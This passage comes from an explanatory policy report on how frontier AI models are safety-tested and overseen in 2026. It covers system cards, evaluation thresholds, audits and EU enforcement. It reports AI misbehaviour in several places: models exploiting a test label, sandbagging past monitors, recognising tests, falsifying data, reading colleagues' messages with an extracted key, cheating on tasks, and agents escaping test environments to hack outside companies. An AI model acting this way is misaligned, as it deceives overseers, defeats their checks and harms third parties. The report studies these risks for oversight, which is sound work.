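| Vetted research access | Approved researchers study the data and publish findings | Trade secrets and harmful material, if the rules are strict | Individual claims, and the cost of secure access |

A public summary would be easier to defend if developers could withhold trade secrets from it. SB 53 already lets developers redact the reports it requires, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against claims like xAI's. If AB 2013 had the same provision, xAI would lose much of its property argument. Developers might then redact almost everything, so the state would need to see the full text and be able to challenge redactions.

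California's AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require developers to keep records of the copyrighted works they knowingly used and to answer individual owners who ask about their own works. An illustrator could find out whether a particular drawing was used, and the developer would reveal little to rivals about the rest of its data. In July 2025, legislators postponed the bill until 2026.

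The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that AB 412 would crush small developers and strengthen the largest companies. No complete, searchable database shows who owns which works, so a start-up would struggle to match billions of files to their owners, whereas a large company could pay for the staff and licences. This is a strong objection to making developers identify every work in advance, but a weaker one if the owner supplies a copy of the work or its web address and the developer searches for it. Thousands of requests could still overwhelm a small team, so a law based on requests would need a size threshold or a shared search service. A public summary avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to match anything to an owner.

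The federal TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners go through the courts to subpoena a developer for records that identify their work, if they believed in good faith that the developer had used it. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Owners could find out whether they had a case without filing a full lawsuit. The bill would not ease developers' fear of being sued, and a small company could still face many subpoenas. Neither bill would help a buyer worried about bias or a researcher looking for dangerous material.

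Regulators can receive much more detail than the public. The AI Office has the power to request confidential documentation, which it could use to check a company's claim that it had removed hazardous papers from its training data, without publishing the papers' titles. Copyright owners would gain little from this unless the regulator also answered their questions.

Vetted research access would suit questions that require experts to examine the data itself. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to training data. A biosecurity team could bring a confidential list of dangerous papers, search the data on the developer's own computers, and publish only the number it found. Researchers could use the same arrangement to measure how many benchmark questions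 had leaked into the training data. The developer shouldn't choose the researchers or control what they publish, and it would need to keep the data it had used so that they could search it.

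## How safety testing before release works and what it can show

Developers can't test directly whether a new model would help someone cause a disaster, so they measure something related and argue from the result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model on 3 September 2026, has enough detail for readers to follow one of these arguments in full.

### A virology test from start to finish

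OpenAI begins by describing the harm, and its Preparedness Framework sets two levels of concern for biology. A model is "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. For the High level, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and kept the details private because they could help a real attacker. OpenAI believes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists gain by doing experiments and rarely write down.

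The company then chose four sets of questions to stand in for that skill. One comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has 322 questions written by virologists about troubleshooting experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations of answers and ten allow 1,024.

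The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. A model may fail a question it could have answered because the prompt was clumsy, it lacked a tool, or it was trained to refuse questions about viruses. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software. To allow for refusals, it also calculated a second score that counts each one as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
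|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra's score on the know-how test exceeds the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Based on its scores, Astra appears to have answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped 16. Its plain score is below the threshold, but its adjusted score is above it. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own calculations. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

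A threshold chosen in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome score. For the virology test, OpenAI based the threshold on the scores of 36 human experts, who averaged 22.1%. It set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who outscored 80% of the others. With 322 questions, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 5 percentage points, so the model is clearly above the threshold. The result for published protocols is less certain. Astra's adjusted score is almost 9 points below the threshold, but with only 108 questions, the margin of error is also about 9 points.

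Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. The company thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and is considering retiring them.

OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level. In one, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of a human protein and has to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, against a threshold of 0.60. It also scored below the threshold on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the Critical level. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds were difficult to set. Most of them rest largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, which is a weaker basis than how well people did on the same test.

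### Testing the safeguards and deciding on release

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards would stop people from using the dangerous ability. Testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. On a fixed set of prompts about severe biological dangers, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement is smaller than this gap, because OpenAI had used prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

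A persistent attacker could still get a harmful answer from a model with a refusal rate of 98.2%. If each new prompt had an independent 1.8% chance of working, someone who tried 50 of them would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. OpenAI replies that one harmful answer would probably not be enough, since an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It also uses separate AI systems to check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it can suspend or ban users who keep asking.

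SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives vary in risk, so the 17% of requests that Astra failed to refuse were not all serious failures. The difference between 82.9% and 98.2% shows how much a refusal rate depends on who writes the requests.

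Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks, and they had more information than ordinary users about which safeguard had blocked their attempts. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and it added protections against them.

OpenAI's staff put the evidence in an internal report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Everyone who took part in the decision worked for OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model. The system card summarizes the internal report for the public.

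Anthropic uses a similar pair of thresholds, one for help with existing biological and chemical weapons and one for help with new ones. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Its reasons were of a different kind from OpenAI's. It said that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the higher threshold for Mythos 5.1, and that it could not readily replace scarce human experts. This reasoning may describe the model better than a numerical cutoff does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

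### Why hacking tests can prove more

Nobody can ethically build a biological weapon to check whether the virology questions were a good substitute, but hacking tests can come much closer to a real attack. Before Astra's release, OpenAI published two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model reaches that level if it meets either one. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

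OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in. They monitored the test for safety but gave no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This result needs much less interpretation than a virology score because the model carried out the dangerous task itself, in a laboratory.

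Still, one success doesn't show how broad the ability is. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it solved none of the seven hardest challenges and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

Hacking tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it knew from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second version using only flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

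Some errors in a test come from how it was built. In an older biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that there was only one from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". The finished model scored 0%, while picking one protein at random would score 20% on average, which suggests that the score depended on more than knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

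### Novices in a real laboratory

The virology questions are useful evidence only if a model that answers them well can also help a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

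Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on biology tests, including SecureBio's virology questions.

The participants' experience suggests why good answers did not lead to more success. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that an expert might have spotted but a novice could not easily detect.

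But the study found some signs that AI helped. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

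The study was too small to rule out a large effect on the main result. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and about 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that a study of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

It also doesn't answer the question for later models. The participants used models from the middle of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only partway through the study. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the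 work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is easier than performing one. Together they suggest that a high virology score is a reason to investigate further, but weaker evidence that a novice could make a virus. OpenAI accepts that more laboratory studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High.

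### What it means when a test finds no failures

Other tests look for bad behaviour instead of dangerous knowledge, and developers hope to see none. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. Suppose that a model fails at a true rate of p, and that each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A run of 300 clean trials therefore can't comfortably rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. In general, when no trial fails, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

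Two of the tests in OpenAI's card had far more trials. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no falsified data in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. In a simulation, OpenAI also had Astra redo part of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. OpenAI's monitoring system found no case at the highest level of severity, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan.

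| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These limits hold only if the test cases resemble real use, and small changes to the instructions can greatly affect the results. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Apollo similarly found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs without the explanation of the harm. A customer who writes vague instructions may therefore see far more failures than a test with careful instructions would predict.

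The trials also have to be independent, and the tester has to notice every failure. Coding tasks from a single company probably resemble one another, so 54,218 of them may provide less evidence than 54,218 independent trials. If the monitoring system misses half the failures, the plausible failure rate doubles. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

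Tests of this kind are better for comparing models. In the coding simulation, Astra had 34 cases at the second-highest severity level, such as extracting a secret key and using it to read colleagues' messages without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 on the same tasks. The true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower for both models, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

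### Weak elicitation and short testing periods

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out abilities that its tests missed. Outside testers also have difficulty finding an upper limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

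Removing a model's refusals is one of the most direct ways to draw out more of its capabilities. Developers do this by training "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. These versions don't always score higher. On the test of altered proteins, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

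A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, it underperformed in ways that monitors built to detect sandbagging did not catch. OpenAI notes that the model was following instructions, so the result does not show that Astra sandbagged in its real tests. But it does mean that monitoring alone can't rule out that possibility.

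Outside testers often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute also had limited time and did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks.

Testers with little time depend more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This can be sensible when time is short, since a company's staff know much more about a model than an outside tester can learn in two weeks, but it works only if their answers are complete and accurate.

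Testers may also examine a different version from the one the public gets. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch on 9 November. METR directs readers to a later assessment, based on much more internal information, for its broader view of how far AI has automated Anthropic's research. Testing early gives a developer time to respond to the findings, but somebody then has to check that the findings still hold after later changes to the model.

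### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave better than usual. Testers often look for signs of this awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

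A model may also recognise a test without stating this in its output. Anthropic therefore uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and rates how strongly awareness of a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

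cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism. If Mythos 5.2 behaved better whenever it recognised a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. It might also have behaved worse, because it thought that nothing real was at stake, and then the audit would make it look more dangerous. The 43% figure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

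The UK institute faced the same uncertainty about Astra's simulated attacks. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute noted that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

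One of the two main ways developers respond to models recognizing tests is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI did this by using its staff's past coding tasks. When another AI model was asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks.

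Developers can also check whether a result holds without the cases where the model noticed the test. OpenAI did this for the coding tasks and still found about 57% fewer serious cases for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The check depends on the model's written reasoning reliably showing whether it noticed the test, and OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes there far better than earlier models could. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

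### Use inside the company before release

A developer's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before the public can, so testing before release may still come after the model is in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during this period the models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

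Some dangers exist even if a model is never released to the public. A thief could steal the weights, or a model working on the company's own systems could damage them. Testing can also be dangerous. Difficult hacking exercises that OpenAI had set for earlier models led to an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and testing.

OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of Astra, limited access to them, and required the model to pass a set of behavioural tests before staff could use it. Staff then had restricted access for an initial period. OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing, and planned to recommend security controls to outside organisations running the riskier tests. Anthropic also reviews its models before using them internally.

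These controls partly answer the objection that release is too late to test a model. Internal use also produces evidence that an artificial test can't, such as the 54,218 coding tasks OpenAI drew from real work. But employees are a poor substitute for the public, because they have little reason to attack the model and mostly use it for software and research. Months without trouble inside the company are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

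### What the rules demand

EU law imposes the most direct duty to test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The developer must include adversarial testing, and must also assess and reduce the risks it finds. A developer that relied on tests that had long been too easy for its models could therefore fail to meet this duty, even if it described the tests honestly.

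The Act doesn't specify which tests to use. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds some detail for developers that sign it. They assess four kinds of risk: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In their report to the AI Office, they explain why they consider the risk acceptable. The developer still chooses the questions and sets the thresholds, but an official can ask it to justify a figure such as 31% for a virology test.

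California's SB 53 prescribes no tests. If a large developer's own safety framework calls for a weak test, the developer can comply by running it and reporting it accurately. The framework must also cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company.

Government testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Government institutes can build tests that a company might not think of or might not want to run. The British institute, for example, used recent real cases to design its test of Astra's attacks outside the exercise. But the institutes depend on what the developer provides. In the British institute's long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

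In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. It follows from the June executive order on voluntary government review, so developers can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The tests cover only hacking, so testing the biological capabilities of a model like Astra is left to its developer and any outside testers the developer invites.

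## Who checks developers' claims and who can stop a release

A developer usually chooses its own tests, grades the results and decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The table lists several ways other people can check that decision, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the checker can see | What can follow | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reading | Published documents and the released model | Criticism or a complaint | Wherever developers publish |
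| Whistleblowing | Whatever an employee has seen | An investigation | California and the EU, among others |
| Penalties for false statements | Evidence that officials manage to obtain | A fine | California now, New York from January 2027 |
| Outside review | What the developer agrees to show | A critical report | Voluntary |
| Independent audit | Internal records, staff and systems | A formal finding | Illinois from 2028 |
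| Testing by a regulator | The model itself, including its weights | Orders, fines or withdrawal from the market | EU |
| Approval before release | Whatever the regulator demands | No release | Proposed in Congress |

The order is only rough, since an employee with the right documents can reveal more than a careless audit.

### Readers and whistleblowers

Reading a developer's documents works best for finding omissions and contradictions, which is how the Midas Project noticed that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards. But a reader can't tell from the documents that a developer ran a test and left out the result, or that it copied a score incorrectly.

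An employee might know whether a developer's claims are true. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential tool for them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also lists a complaint tool and a separate reporting channel for downstream developers, who may be the first outsiders to notice that a model doesn't match its documentation. But a whistleblower has to recognise the problem and be willing to risk their career to report it. If only five people saw a test result, the company may easily guess who reported it.

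### Penalties for false or missing reports

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. From January, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's maximum is much higher, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

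A fine deters false statements only if someone can detect them. Soon after SB 53 became law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. So far this looks right. The best-documented accusations under SB 53, both against OpenAI, came from the Midas Project, and neither has led to a publicly known fine.

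### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the best case for SB 53's approach. Singer and colleagues argue that if policymakers write detailed rules now, they may lock in ones that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

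ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but says the law has no systematic way to verify anything. It also sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks. A developer could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. SB 53 itself would not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

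Both sides draw on the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues introduced the phrase "trust but verify" in that report, and ARI quotes its warning that transparency alone is insufficient, as the history of the tobacco industry showed.

ARI describes the statute more accurately. SB 53 gives the state reports to read, but it doesn't require developers to admit auditors or let officials test a model. Singer and colleagues' argument works better as a plan for what California could add to the law, and they accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models. ARI was mainly arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law. California can amend its statute fairly easily, but Congress might take years to fix a weak one.

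ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final text follows California's law instead.

### What outside reviewers find

Outside review can correct a developer's account of itself. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and found that it understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. METR had also used Anthropic's internal data to reach conclusions that readers could not have drawn from the report. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

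But readers can't check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up too. That is a plausible safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR isn't selling the model, but Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

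Reviewers who test models that are already on sale don't need a developer's cooperation. In early December, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs the same tests on rival models. Among other things, it measures how often an AI agent cheats on a task, across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
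| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

System cards rarely allow this kind of comparison, because each company picks its own tests. The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, so a buyer can't judge one model by its developer's record with another. A tracker of released models can warn customers, but it can't prevent a release. Developers may also learn to do well on its scenarios without reducing cheating elsewhere.

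### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a careful review is worth little if the model customers get differs from the one reviewed. In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raised the problem of proving that the two are the same. They can differ without any dishonesty, because a model can change between review and launch. METR got its early look at Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the launch.

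A tester with access to the weights could record their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The developer would then have to show that the computers serving customers run weights with the same fingerprint. Some chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which would help, but the tester has to trust the chip's maker and check that customers' requests go to those chips.

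Two models can have matching fingerprints but different safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would because they have the same weights, so the fingerprint would have to cover the safeguards and standing instructions too. Developers also often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely even if the model behaves almost the same.

A tester could instead send the same kinds of prompt to the tested version and the public one and compare the responses. If the refusal rate for dangerous requests had fallen from 98% to 95%, about 600 prompts to each version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. This needs no special hardware, but it only finds differences in what the tester thought to ask about. A dishonest developer could also identify the tester's account and send its prompts to a safer version, much as Volkswagen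 programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

### Auditors

Unlike a reviewer, an auditor has defined access and a defined question to answer. The question can be whether the developer followed its own safety framework or whether that framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could pass the first kind of audit every year.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, included both. Trahan has since revised it, but the original text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a useful example.

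Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have hired an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor would have seen unredacted records, and the developer would have published a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have needed an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would have judged whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would have sent a report to the department and the developer at the same time. By contrast, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus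 5.5 before publication.

The bill defined adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This principle is sensible but very hard to audit. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In early September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills intended to increase the supply of auditors, though neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary system for verification organisations, including requirements on their expertise, according to a California State Senate press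 release. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The White House may bring auditors in sooner. In September 2026, companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no fine.

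### What the EU can do

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

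The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets the rules for testing, took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and can inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can have as much access as the developer's own employees, and the developer can't impose restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

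The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would trace the Commission's access, where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests or give the testers a special version of the model. Together with access to the hosting computers, this power is probably the best legal tool for checking that the tested model is the one in use.

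If the Commission brings in outside experts, it chooses them itself. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons.

A normal case would move fairly slowly. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious harm and it has preliminarily found that the developer broke the Act. This comes close to a power to stop a release, but developers do not need permission in advance, so the Commission has to notice the danger in time.

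The AI Act's scientific panel can send the Commission an alert if a simple majority of its members agree. The alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model and demand measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The staff is small for the job. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that would use the powers at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil's Associated Press report, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (2026), then described an expansion of 38 people. These figures may count some of the same people, so they should not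 be added together. On any of these counts, the unit is well below the 160 people that the organisation Pour Demain thinks supervision of general-purpose models will need by 2030, a recommendation cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found its approach very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have their documents ready, and it asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about testing and risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission also sent many questions about copyright.

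The harder cases concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but did not name the companies.

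According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Its research exemption generally excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape testing. The exemption seems less likely to apply to a model already on sale, and The Next Web reported that one of the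 two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which would support a broader reading of the Act.

The answer matters beyond these two companies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers such tests, the strongest regulator in the field could fine a developer for a poor risk assessment of a released model but might have no authority over an experiment that damaged somebody's computers.

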